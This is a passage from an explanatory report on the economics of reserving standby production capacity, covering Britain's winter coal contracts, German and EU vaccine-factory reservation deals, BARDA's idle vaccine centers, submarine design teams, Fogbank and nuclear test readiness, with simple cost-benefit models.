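The government had to decide before it knew how the winter would turn out, so one day of running doesn't make the contracts a mistake. A fairer test is how long a shortage it would have had to expect. Suppose each megawatt-hour the grid fails to deliver does £10,000 of harm (an invented figure). At full output the five units would then prevent about £24 million of harm an hour, and the contracts would pay for themselves after 12.5 hours. If the government thought there was a 10% chance of a serious shortage, that shortage would have to last about 125 hours to justify their cost, or three hours every evening for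 six weeks.

That test is hard to meet, though a long interruption of gas supplies in a cold winter might have met it. The contracts look expensive unless the government thought such an interruption fairly likely, or feared that a shortage could spread into a much wider blackout.

The operator could recover some of the cost by selling the unused coal, although by August 2023 it had not sold any. The contracts also stopped the stations from selling emergency power at very high prices, which they had done the winter before. A review published by NESO, as the operator was later renamed, found that this made price spikes less frequent.

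That same winter, the operator also created a reserve by paying households and businesses to use less electricity at busy times. The scheme cost £11 million, less than a third as much per kilowatt as the coal. Over its two live events, it cut demand by around 300 megawatts at most and saved only 0.8 gigawatt-hours in total, which the coal units could have generated in 20 minutes. It could replace some of the coal on an evening when supply was tight, but not during weeks of gas shortage.

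In March 2023 the government asked to extend the contracts for another winter. EDF and Drax said that their units would not be available and began decommissioning them, according to Current±'s *EDF and Drax coal units begin decommissioning process* (2023). The break-even rule assumes that the buyer can keep paying w indefinitely. When somebody else owns the capacity and wants to close it, the buyer may be able to renew only at a much higher price, or not at all.

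### Storing the output instead

A buyer can also stockpile the product instead of keeping a factory warm. A stockpile is available immediately, but its cost rises with each month of supply it holds, while a warm factory costs the same however long the emergency lasts.

Let k be the yearly cost of holding enough stock to meet one month's demand, including storage, interest and replacing whatever expires. A stockpile that covers the m months saved by warm capacity costs m·k a year. The buyer still has to pay S to rebuild when the danger arrives. Stored output is therefore cheaper than warm capacity if

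m·k + λ·S < w

With the earlier numbers and λ at 4%, this is true if k is below €0.7 million.

Suppose a warm factory still takes two months to start, and a closed one takes eight. The table gives each plan's average yearly cost in millions of euros, including the harm from delay, for an emergency that lasts longer than eight months.

| Plan | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No factory and no stock | 10.4 | 10.4 |
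| Warm factory only | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Eight months of stock, no factory | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Warm factory and two months of stock | 7.0 | 6.0 |

If stock is expensive to hold, the best plan is to keep the factory warm and hold just enough stock to cover its start-up time. If stock is cheap to hold, the buyer can store the full eight months' supply and close the factory. An extra month of stock is worth holding during the start-up period only if k is less than λ·h, which is €1.2 million here.

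Stockpiles suit products that keep well and that the buyer can specify in advance, which rules out a vaccine against an unknown virus. Stockpiles also run out, so a factory is safer if an emergency might last for years or if nobody can say how much of the product it will require. In those cases, the eight-month figure is a guess.

Continuing F-22 production amounts to stockpiling, because the Air Force would have had to buy the aircraft before knowing whether it needed them. It would have received 75 more aircraft for $13.0 billion, less than it would have paid for them from a warm line. If the only alternative were to close the line and possibly restart it two years later, continuing would be cheaper on average if the probability of wanting the aircraft was above about 76%. This estimate excludes the harm from getting the aircraft late, which favors building early, and the cost of basing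 and operating them, which RAND left out and which favors waiting.

Some buyers can store an input instead of the finished product. Britain could buy coal and keep it beside the power stations because it had no way to store a winter's electricity. The plants also needed workers, and staffing was one of the operator's worries. Current± reported that a shortage of workers might make some units unavailable for part of the winter.

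## Contracts that reserve vaccine factories, and what they return

Britain's coal contracts lasted only one winter, but governments that reserve vaccine factories want suppliers who will stay for years. Germany signed five reservation contracts in 2022, and the European Union followed with four in 2023.

### From qualification to purchase

To qualify for a German contract, a company has to show that it can make at least 80 million doses a year and start delivering in the fourth month after an order. The core steps of production must take place at its own sites in Germany. It also has to secure critical supplies through EU suppliers or by keeping its own stock. The federal government explained these terms to members of parliament in the Bundestag's *Aufgaben des neu errichteten Zentrums für Pandemie-Impfstoffe und Therapeutika* (2022).

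Each company writes a readiness plan that covers staff, production lines and raw materials, and ZEPAI must approve any change to it. ZEPAI can audit the company directly or send an independent auditor. Drug regulators carry out their ordinary inspections separately. After the first five years on standby, the two sides can agree on up to three one-year extensions, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut.

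The government decides when to order. Its first order must cover at least 40 million doses, and it can order at most 400 million a year from one company. It may pick an approved vaccine or one still in development. If the vaccine is still in development, the company has to seek approval, and it can start production early so that doses are ready when the regulators decide. If approval doesn't come within a year of the first order, production stops and the contract returns to standby. The government can still order another vaccine later, though it may have to pay for doses that nobody can use.

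The budget allowed up to 2.861 billion euros for the fees from 2023 to 2029, peaking at 605 million in both 2025 and 2026. In those peak years, reserving yearly capacity for 400 million doses from five suppliers would have cost about 1.51 euros per dose. The three remaining contracts cost about 1.40 euros per dose.

The EU's version is EU FAB. The European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) ran the tender for HERA, the EU's authority for health emergencies. HaDEA's *EU4Health call to guarantee a fast response to future health emergencies* (2022) gives a yearly budget of 160 million euros. The contracts took another 14 months to sign. Pfizer reserves mRNA capacity in Ireland and Belgium, two Spanish contractors cover protein-based vaccines, and Bilthoven Biologicals in the Netherlands covers vaccines that use a harmless virus as a carrier. Together they hold capacity for 325 million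 doses a year, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). The suppliers must keep their plants up to date, train staff and watch their supply chains. Once a public health emergency is recognised, the European Commission can buy vaccine and activate the network.

If the EU spends its full tender budget of 160 million euros, it will pay about 49 cents per dose, roughly a third of the German price. The signed contracts may cost less. Germany probably pays more partly because it insisted on domestic production and signed with some companies that still had to build plants, whereas the EU could choose among plants in many countries.

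### The contracts in late 2026

Two of Germany's five suppliers, Celonic and the partnership of CureVac and GSK, had left by May 2024. BioNTech then bought CureVac, and it is now closing three German sites, CureVac's in Tübingen and its own in Marburg and Idar-Oberstein. It announced the closures in May 2026 and hoped the whole restructuring would save up to 500 million euros a year, according to Brussels Signal's *Biontech stops Covid vaccine production in Germany* (2026). If Germany's standby budget were split equally among three suppliers, each would get 112 million euros. A fee of that size may pay for reserving part of a plant, but it won't persuade an owner to keep a site open if the rest of the business there is losing money.

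BioNTech spent months looking for buyers for the three German plants among companies that make mRNA, antibodies and cell therapies. It found none, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Keine Käufer gefunden*.

Members of parliament asked how the closures would affect the reserved capacity. In its August 2026 answer, in the Bundestag's *Wirtschaftliches Potenzial der Biotechnologie und aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der BioNTech SE*, the government pointed to the two other German contracts and to EU FAB, which still had 325 million doses in reserve. It did not say that BioNTech's 80 million doses would remain available, but said it would examine the legal consequences if the company could no longer meet its obligations. The government has little other influence over BioNTech, since it owns only 0.6% of the company.

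BioNTech may still meet its obligations. The initial term ends between 2027 and 2029, depending on how long qualification took, and the Marburg plant stays open until early 2028. But BioNTech made its mRNA vaccine at Marburg, and it planned to produce its last German batches in 2026, according to *BioNTech Factory Closures Spark Concerns Over EU Supplies Amid Trade Tensions* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Because BioNTech must carry out the core steps at its own German sites, it would then need a working line elsewhere in the country.

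Without BioNTech, Germany would have 160 million doses a year in reserve instead of the 400 million it originally planned, and Halle would be its only source of mRNA vaccine. EU FAB would help, but its 325 million doses are for all of the EU's about 450 million people.

In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled an award to Moderna of about $590 million, which paid for late-stage development of pandemic flu vaccines and included a right to buy them. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Most of this money was for developing vaccines rather than reserving factories, but a reserved factory is useless without a vaccine to make.

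Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite an estimate in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that Covid-19 vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year. This weighs against Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s argument that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, though Covid-19 vaccines did block transmission less well than officials had hoped.

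The EU is extending the idea to simpler products. HERA planned a tender in May 2026 for nitrile gloves and FFP2 masks, with a budget of 34 million euros over three years and up to three suppliers for each product. The suppliers would hold stockpiles that the Commission has a priority right to buy. If it buys some, the supplier has to refill the stockpile or reserve the same amount of production capacity for the rest of the contract. The EU would then have a stock for the first weeks and warm capacity for later. But 34 million euros is a tiny fraction of what Germany alone paid for masks in the last pandemic, so the budget is only enough for a trial.

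### The case for a much larger reserve

Vaccine makers have little commercial reason to hold spare capacity because vaccines sell for far less than they are worth to society. Covid-19 vaccines sold for 6 to 40 dollars. Castillo and colleagues estimated in *Market design to accelerate COVID 19 vaccine supply* (2021) that capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth 17.4 trillion dollars to the world, or over 5,800 dollars per course of annual capacity. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have completed widespread vaccination more than four months sooner.

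Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, calculated what the world would gain by building vaccine capacity before the next pandemic. Their programme would cost 60 billion dollars at the start and about 5 billion a year after that, and would add capacity for 24 billion two-dose courses a year, a third of it for mRNA vaccines. The aim is to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months. At the peak rate of Covid-19 mRNA production, 580 million doses a month, this would take more than a year and a half. The planned number of courses is several times the world's population because much of the capacity will turn out to be unsuitable for the virus.

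The comparison for this programme is a fairly capable response that starts when the pandemic does. There too, governments pay for factories before anyone knows which vaccine works, but shortages of equipment and materials limit new capacity to 4.5 billion courses a year. The early programme reaches 70% about seven months sooner.

| Present value, billions of dollars | Early programme | Start in the pandemic | Difference |
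|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Costs, after rental income | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net gain | 735 | 231 | 504 |

These amounts cover only the next pandemic that is at least half as severe as Covid-19. Under the paper's formula, the chance of one is about 1.5% a year. Because it may be decades away and the model discounts at 4% a year, a dollar of benefit in that pandemic counts as about 28 cents today.

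The model assumes that capacity depreciates by 8% a year, so the programme has to spend about 8% of the original 60 billion, or 5 billion, each year to maintain it. The model also assumes that drug companies rent the capacity for routine vaccines between pandemics, which recovers 70% of its cost. The formula applies the 70% to construction as well as upkeep, so the initial 60 billion counts as only 18 billion.

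That seems optimistic after BioNTech's search for buyers. The company gave overcapacity and too little work as reasons for closing its plants, and a programme that built many more plants would make both problems worse. But even with no rental income, the same formula gives a net gain of about 400 billion dollars.

Glennerster and colleagues also changed their other assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Net gain, billions of dollars |
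|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Pandemics arrive half as often | 293 |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the remaining harm, not 50% | 288 |
| 20% of capacity is already set up for a successful vaccine, not 30% | 425 |
| Discount rate of 6%, not 4% | 328 |
| Worst possible pandemic is half as deadly | 402 |
| No limit on deadliness short of human extinction | 1,255 |

The early programme stays better than waiting unless the probability of a pandemic is cut by a factor of at least 20, or the share of harm that vaccines can prevent falls from 50% to 3% or less. If several assumptions are wrong together, so that pandemics arrive half as often, vaccines prevent only 30% of the remaining harm and only 20% of capacity is set up for a successful vaccine, the gain falls to roughly 130 billion, which is still a good return on the costs in the model.

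### What real fees do to the estimate

The model assumes construction costs of 60 billion dollars for 48 billion doses a year. That is 1.25 dollars per dose, close to what WACKER invested in Halle for each dose it reserves. The model's yearly cost is harder to accept because it is far below what governments pay. Upkeep and 4% interest on the construction cost come to 15 cents per dose, and rental income reduces that to less than 5 cents. The EU budgeted 49 cents and Germany pays about 1.40 euros, even though their suppliers can also earn money from other customers.

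A fee also has to cover trained staff, stocks of raw materials, business the supplier turns away, and profit. The model's costs come from Castillo and colleagues, who used news reports and interviews with industry experts. Glennerster and colleagues found that doubling the cost of capacity made little difference, but the actual fees are about 10 and 30 times the model's net cost.

In the model, a payment made every year until the next pandemic has a present value of about 18 times its yearly amount. The results below count a euro as a dollar for simplicity and leave everything else unchanged.

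| Yearly cost per dose | Net gain from the global programme |
|---|---|
| Model, after rental income: under 5 cents | $504 billion |
| EU FAB: 49 cents | about $120 billion |
| Germany: 1.40 euros | a loss of more than $600 billion |

So the global programme is worth buying at the EU's price but not at Germany's. Buyers might negotiate lower fees for such a large order, but the programme would also compete for scarce engineers and greatly increase demand for rented capacity, which could push fees up.

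High fees are a reason to buy less capacity, because the first factories provide the largest gains. In the model, half the programme yields 303 billion dollars, or 60% of the full gain. At the low costs the model assumes, it would be worth buying well beyond 24 billion courses, since 45 billion would raise the gain to 705 billion dollars. It would be unwise to act on that result before finding out what suppliers would charge.

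### One factory

The break-even rule gives a rough answer for a single factory that reserves capacity for 80 million doses a year, enough for 40 million two-dose courses, in return for an equal share of the German budget. Castillo and colleagues estimated that having capacity for 1.5 billion courses a year three months earlier would have been worth 1.3 trillion dollars during Covid-19, or 867 dollars per course of annual capacity.

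| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of three months in a pandemic like Covid-19 (40 million × $867) | $35 billion |
| Average per year, if such a pandemic has a 1% yearly chance | $350 million |
| After allowing for failed vaccines, unusable capacity and other remedies | $80 million |
| Yearly fee at the German rate | €112 million |
| Yearly fee at the EU FAB rate | €39 million |

The 35 billion is close to other estimates. A slide presentation of the same research, *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), values additional capacity at 600 to 1,000 dollars per course, or 24 to 40 billion for this factory. At a 1% yearly chance, avoiding the need to rebuild a plant like Halle is worth only about 1 million a year.

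The drop from 350 million to 80 million comes from three assumptions made by Glennerster and colleagues. The first is that mRNA vaccines have a 65% chance of working against the next virus. The second is that, if one works, 70% of the capacity is usable, either immediately or after a switch to another vaccine. The third is that vaccines can prevent only half of the remaining harm, because treatments and other measures deal with the rest or because some people refuse vaccination. Multiplying the three percentages leaves about 23% of the original value.

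A factory at the EU's price therefore returns about twice its fee, while one at Germany's price returns less than it costs. But the 867 dollars is a world average, and rich countries lose more income in a pandemic and spend more to prevent each death. In the same model, a programme for the United States alone gains 183 dollars per person, compared with about 64 for the global programme. Germany's fee is justified if the value there is only around one and a half times the world average, so its contracts are probably worth having, though not by the margin that the global estimate suggests.

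The three months are a cautious choice, far less than the Halle plant took to build. But if Germany had no plant of its own, doses would start arriving from other countries' factories long before it finished one, so the whole construction time shouldn't count as time saved by a reserved factory.

### Rare pandemics, unfamiliar viruses and factories that fail

The 1% is uncertain because large pandemics are rare. Glennerster and colleagues use records since 1600 for the relative frequency of small and large epidemics, and data from the last 20 years for the overall rate. They estimate that a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 occurs on average once every 105 years.

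That figure is based on a Covid-19 death rate of 0.32 people per thousand each year. But Glennerster, Che and colleagues count 21.3 million deaths over three years, or about 0.9 per thousand each year, and by their formula a pandemic that deadly comes only once in about 215 years. (This hardly changes their global result, which adds up the losses from pandemics of different sizes.) Other researchers they cite expect one at least every 50 years. The factory would return less than 40 million dollars a year if such a pandemic came every 215 years, and about 160 million if it came every 50.

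The factory calculation also assumes every pandemic is like Covid-19, which leaves out the worst ones. In the global model, removing the limit on deadliness more than doubles the gain. Nobody has data on pandemics deadlier than any in the historical record, so how much weight to give them is a judgment. A government that wants insurance against the worst cases has a reason to pay more than the table supports, provided it believes that staff would still come to work and suppliers would still deliver in such a pandemic.

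Even a well-maintained factory may be unable to make the right vaccine for an unfamiliar virus. The model assumes a 50% chance that both mRNA and other types of vaccine work, a 15% chance that only mRNA does, a 15% chance that only the others do, and a 20% chance that nothing works. It also assumes that switching a production line from a failed vaccine to a successful one takes two months for mRNA and six months for other types, and that switching between mRNA and other types is too slow to help during a pandemic. Under these assumptions, a buyer with only mRNA plants has a 65% chance of being able to use them, while a buyer with both types has an 80% chance of being able to use at least some.

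This is a good argument for several smaller contracts that cover different technologies, even if they cost more per dose. Germany took this approach with its original five contracts, and EU FAB still covers three types. HERA is also preparing a 16-million-euro reserve of experimental vaccines against Marburg virus and Sudan ebolavirus, which doctors could test as soon as an outbreak began. For those two viruses, the reserve would shorten a part of the lead time that factory contracts can't.

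The model does not include a separate probability that a reserved factory fails. During Covid-19, cross-contamination prevented the American contractor Emergent BioSolutions from supplying Johnson & Johnson vaccine as its reserve contracts required. If all the reserved factories failed together in half of pandemics, the global gain would fall from 504 billion dollars to about 235 billion. The single factory would return about 40 million a year, which is roughly the EU's fee and far below Germany's.

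Glennerster and colleagues recommend that owners use reserved lines to make other vaccines between pandemics, because regular production shows whether a line works. Glennerster, Che and colleagues suggest that a buyer could also rotate routine vaccine orders among reserve plants. Production is probably a better test of a plant than an audit, but governments may have to pay for some of those orders themselves when commercial demand is as weak as it was for BioNTech.

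## How idle factories and teams lose readiness

Cross-contamination stopped Emergent BioSolutions from making Covid-19 vaccine at a plant in Baltimore. The plant was part of a reserve that the US government had been preparing since 2012. When the pandemic came, the buildings and equipment were in place, but the staff had little practice making vaccine on a large scale.

### Three vaccine factories with almost no work

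During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the United States developed an effective vaccine but could not supply it widely until the virus had spread. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) responded in 2012 with three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Emergent ran the one in Baltimore, Texas A&M University the one in College Station, and a flu vaccine maker now called CSL Seqirus the one in North Carolina. The centers had to be able to produce at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic. Between pandemics, they would train workers and help other developers make vaccines and drugs.

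The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reported in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the government spent about $400 million on setting up the three sites, and their operators added about $205 million. But from 2012 until the pandemic, the HHS office in charge, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), ordered only $33 million of work, or about $4 million a year for the whole programme. Officials said that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year, so annual orders came to less than a twentieth of the $90 million to $180 million that three would have needed.

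In 2018 a joint team from BARDA and the Defense Department found that two of the sites were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7%. A similar Defense Department plant was using 38%, which the team also considered far too low.

BARDA had expected outside customers to keep the sites busy, but few came. Manufacturers feared that the government would force them out in an emergency. They also worried about delays at sites with no record of making approved products, and the sites could not build that record without customers.

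Without regular production, the sites did not hire enough experienced workers or get enough time on the equipment to validate a process (prove through repeated runs that it reliably makes vaccine of the required quality). BARDA's few orders were mostly for small batches, such as those for clinical trials, which were poor practice for making millions of doses.

Idle sites were also harder to assess. BARDA officials told GAO that it was difficult to judge a site that was making nothing, and that their oversight was more limited when a site had no order. They also had a reason to avoid formally declaring a site ready, because BARDA would then have had to pay for its upkeep. BARDA had no money for upkeep. It had requested some, but HHS left the request out of its budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2020.

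In 2020 Emergent was discussing reservations of its space through December 2021 with several vaccine developers, according to BioProcess International (2020), so BARDA gave it a $628 million order without inviting other bids. Over two years BARDA paid Emergent and Texas A&M more than $750 million to hold capacity for Covid-19 products. (CSL Seqirus had left the programme in 2018.) By the officials' estimate, that money could have kept both sites ready for 6 to 13 years, though some of it paid for hiring and equipment that a pandemic order might have required anyway.

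The staff then had to create quality control systems before they could start production. BARDA sent experts and held daily calls with both sites. Emergent still had to stop production from April to July 2021 because of the contamination. That November, Emergent and BARDA ended the contract. Auditors found inconsistent records at Texas A&M's main subcontractor. None of the sites could make vaccine reliably for the national population, and in 2022 HHS announced the end of the programme.

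Most of this explanation comes from BARDA and site officials, who would probably rather blame a lack of money than bad management. Emergent had the worst failure even though it had received $32 million of the $33 million in early orders, which suggests that idleness was not the only cause. Still, small batches had given Emergent little of the practice it needed, and idleness was probably a large part of the problem at both sites.

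The successor is the Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium (BioMaP-Consortium). BARDA wants to attract large manufacturers whose commercial work keeps their staff in practice, so that it can pay less for upkeep. In 2022 it aimed to make enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days of identifying a threat. But BARDA then had no dedicated funding for the programme and only half the contracting staff it needed across all its work. Officials at one of the old sites also expected manufacturers to remain wary of a government that could take over their capacity.

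GAO had recommended a better system for managing these risks and now considers that recommendation implemented. According to GAO, BARDA produced a risk management document in September 2025 and showed in May 2026 that the programme office uses a tool to track risks. These steps improve management, but they provide little evidence of whether the consortium could deliver vaccine in 130 days.

### Submarine designers between projects

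Specialist teams can lose readiness in much the same way. In the mid-2000s the US Navy was finishing the design of its Virginia-class attack submarine and, for the first time since it began building nuclear submarines, had no new class to design next. It asked RAND how to preserve the ability to design nuclear submarines. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) found that keeping a core of designers would cost less than letting the teams shrink and rebuilding them later.

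RAND simulated the workforce at the two shipyards that had designed nuclear submarines, Electric Boat and Newport News. New hires are less productive at first, so a yard that starts with too few experienced people finishes late. RAND added 1% to the cost for every 1% of delay. (That ratio roughly fits the Ohio and Virginia classes, but the Seawolf design took about twice as long as planned and cost about three times as much.)

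The main case assumes that design of a new missile submarine starts in 2014 and should take 15 years. Costs are in 2006 dollars.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping those without other work | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| That cost plus the new design | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| New design if the team shrinks first | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
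| Delay if the team shrinks first | about 3 years | about 7 years |

At Electric Boat, spending $0.6 billion during the gap makes the later design $1.0 billion cheaper. At Newport News, spending $0.9 billion saves $3.0 billion. One reason for the difference is that Newport News would have less other design work after finishing a new aircraft carrier, and so fewer experienced people to rebuild from.

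RAND assumed the Navy would definitely order the submarine. These figures imply that keeping the core would pay for itself as long as the probability of an order was above about 60% at Electric Boat, or 30% at Newport News. Counting the harm from getting a submarine years late would lower both thresholds.

The shipyards supplied the data on hiring, training and productivity, and they stood to gain if the Navy paid to keep their staff. RAND did compare the data with figures from other shipyards. It also tried more optimistic assumptions, which lowered the best number of staff to keep to 650 at Electric Boat and 750 at Newport News.

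Designers need suitable work as well as pay to stay proficient. Both shipyards believed that designers who spend more than a year supporting existing submarines begin to lose their skill at designing new ones. RAND considered other work for them, but every option had a drawback. Upgrades to the Virginia class would rarely change the hull's basic shape. A design that nobody intends to build typically occupies only 25 to 50 people, who never learn how it would have turned out. Designing non-nuclear submarines for export would exercise every skill except the nuclear ones, but there were few buyers. Allies could share work, as when Electric Boat helped Britain finish the drawings for its Astute submarines. But this would fill a gap only if the two countries' projects came one after the other, and each country would have to share secrets.

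RAND's preferred solution was to start the real project five years early, in 2009, and spread it over 20 years. Hardly anyone would then be idle, and the total cost would fall to about $2.9 billion at either yard. The main risk was that the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine went to sea.

The Navy now faces another gap in submarine design work because budget limits led it to postpone buying its next attack submarine from 2035 to 2040. According to Congressional Research Service's *Navy Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program* (2025), the Navy calls this gap "a significant challenge" that it will manage. It requested $622.8 million for research and development on the new submarine in fiscal year 2026, which should keep at least some designers in practice.

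### Fogbank

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, had to rebuild its ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead for submarine missiles. NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant survived.

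NNSA recognised the danger in 2000 and had a sensible plan. It would open a new factory by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. In the meantime it would practise in the pilot plant and look into a substitute material.

The factory opened about a year late, partly because nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years. NNSA interrupted work at the pilot plant after 2003 because it needed the money for other warheads. It dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet its own report on an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

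In March 2007 the final batches of Fogbank had problems. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, and the problems cost $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million went to the Pantex plant in Texas, which kept technicians on standby but could not start assembling warheads.

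NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In a reply that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blames the difficulty of starting any complex process from scratch, and concedes that retirements made the work harder. It also says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a written recipe rarely contains everything that experienced workers know, and it may omit something that matters. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which introduces a Los Alamos article on the recovery, suggests that the key was an impurity. If so, better records might not have helped, since the original workers may never have known that the impurity was important.

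### Nuclear test readiness

The United States last conducted an explosive nuclear test in 1992. It maintains the ability to test again within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. This timeline dates from Bill Clinton's presidency.

The lead time for a nuclear test depends heavily on what kind of test the president wants. Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* reported a Pentagon official's statement that a test with minimal diagnostics would take only months. A quick explosion might send a political signal, but scientists would learn much less from it than from a fully instrumented test. So a promised lead time is not very informative unless the buyer also specifies the output.

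The cost of this readiness is hard to determine. NNSA has had no separate programme for it since fiscal year 2010, according to Congressional Research Service findings reported by ThePricer. The agency funds the relevant people and equipment through broader weapons budgets, so Congress has difficulty seeing whether readiness is shrinking. A former senior NNSA official estimated that even a simple test could cost more than $100 million on top of this, according to The Independent.

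NNSA runs subcritical experiments in Nevada, which stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Work at the site also includes a new access shaft (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2026). These projects presumably keep some of the skills of scientists and underground crews in use. But no American team has contained and measured a nuclear explosion in more than 30 years, and most of the people who did so have probably retired.

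In autumn 2025 President Trump called for testing to begin "immediately". Around the same time, Scheber (2025) urged the government to survey its test capabilities and restore the ability to run a fully instrumented test within two years. Scheber also wanted Congress to put money in an escrow account so that preparations could start without a new budget decision.

The 2027 budget request did not follow that advice. It has no line for nuclear testing (Exchange Monitor, 2026), even though NNSA asked for $32.8 billion, 29% more than the year before (Congressional Research Service, *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, 2026). In July 2026 NNSA was still maintaining the stockpile without explosive tests and had not fully assessed how much money its scientific workforce needs (GAO, 2026).

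### What lost readiness costs

Let r stand for readiness. If working capacity saves B in an emergency, the average net benefit per year is

r·λ·B − w

where λ and w are the yearly probability of an emergency and the yearly cost, as in the break-even rule. In the worked case for that rule, B was €200 million and λ was 4%. A perfectly reliable plant is then worth €8 million a year before the premium, and each ten percentage points of readiness are worth €0.8 million.

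Suppose one contract costs €5 million a year and provides 90% readiness. Another costs €3 million because the supplier skips practice runs and lets experienced staff go, which lowers readiness to 50%. The expensive contract has a net benefit of €2.2 million a year and the cheaper one €1 million, because the cheaper contract saves €2 million in fees but loses €3.2 million in expected benefit.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of BARDA's decisions. By the earlier estimate, a reserved vaccine factory that works is worth about $80 million a year to the world. BARDA spent little more than $1 million a year per site instead of the $30 million to $60 million that officials said was necessary. Assuming $30 million was needed, underfunding was a mistake if it lowered readiness by more than 36 percentage points, which seems likely given what happened. Assuming $60 million was needed, readiness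 would have had to fall by more than 73 points, and even a well-funded site would be worth keeping only if its readiness was above 75%.

A plant that fails can be worse than useless if the buyer was relying on it. Suppose officials take three months to discover that the plant doesn't work, and only then turn to the alternative they would otherwise have used from the start. At €30 million a month, the delay costs €90 million. The average saving in an emergency is then 200r − 90(1 − r), in millions of euros. This is negative if readiness is below 31%, in which case the buyer would be better off without the plant even if it were free.

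Readiness also falls quickly when several things have to work together. If staff, equipment, supplies and the production process each have a 90% chance of being ready, and their failures are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four are ready. Spending more on a part that is already in good condition may achieve little. In 2007, for example, even fully prepared technicians at Pantex would have had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

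### Ways to keep capacity in practice

Regular real work is usually the best way to maintain readiness, because it exercises staff, equipment and suppliers together. But the work has to resemble the emergency task closely enough, and small clinical batches did not. A busy plant also has less capacity to spare at short notice. If outside customers fear losing their production slots, the contract can limit how much of the plant the government may take. WACKER, for example, keeps separate shares of capacity at its Halle plant for vaccine and for other customers.

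When an emergency task has no peacetime market but similar work goes on elsewhere, staff can rotate between reserve and normal duty. RAND suggested moving submarine designers between support work and new designs, though it warned that the support work might suffer. If skills begin to fade after about a year, a designer who returns to new designs only every five years will be out of practice for most of that time. And when the Navy has no new submarine to design, its designers have nowhere to rotate to unless an ally has a project under way.

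Tests are most useful for capacity that is otherwise idle. They should be unannounced, because a supplier who knows the date can borrow experienced staff for the day. How often to test depends on how quickly hidden faults appear. Suppose they appear at an average rate of f per year, and each test finds and fixes all of them. With T years between tests, average readiness is

(1 − e^(−f·T)) / (f·T)

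If a fault appears on average once every five years (f = 0.2), average readiness is 91% with yearly tests, 82% with a test every two years and 63% with one every five years. In the €200 million example, moving from a test every five years to one every year is worth about €2.2 million a year, which justifies paying up to about €2.7 million for each extra test.

Real tests miss some faults, so these percentages are optimistic. An unannounced call-out shows how many people turn up, but not whether they can make a million good doses. A full test may also be too expensive or politically impossible. The United States could settle most doubts about its nuclear test readiness by carrying out a test, but that would end a moratorium of more than 30 years.

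The remaining remedy is to pay for demonstrated output. Suppose a supplier spends €4.5 million a year to maintain 90% readiness, or €3 million to maintain 50%. With a fixed annual fee of €5 million, the supplier earns €1.5 million more by letting readiness fall. The buyer could instead pay €1.4 million a year plus €4 million whenever the plant passes a yearly surprise test by making a good batch. The average payment is still €5 million at 90% readiness but falls to €3.4 million at 50%, so the supplier earns slightly more by staying ready.

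Suppliers will probably want a higher average fee for taking that risk. They may also become good at making the test product and little else, so the buyer should vary what it orders. The buyer also has an incentive to want batches to fail, because it saves €4 million each time one does. BARDA avoided declaring its sites ready when it could not afford the consequences. An independent inspector should therefore judge the batch, and the buyer should set the money aside beforehand, much as Scheber proposes for nuclear test preparations.

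## What pilot programmes reveal, and what they miss

A surprise test shows whether existing capacity still works. Before capacity exists, its sponsors often don't know what it will cost or whether it can work at all, and they may not find out by waiting. A government that wants to know whether a clock factory can make artillery parts has to pay one to try, because it could follow the news for ten years without learning the answer.

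### Learning by waiting and learning by working

*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck 1992; journal version 1993) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the job will take, and only doing the work resolves it. Input-cost uncertainty is about the prices of labor, land and materials, and about new regulations that change how much of them the project needs. These prices and regulations change whether or not anyone is building, so a sponsor can learn about them by waiting.

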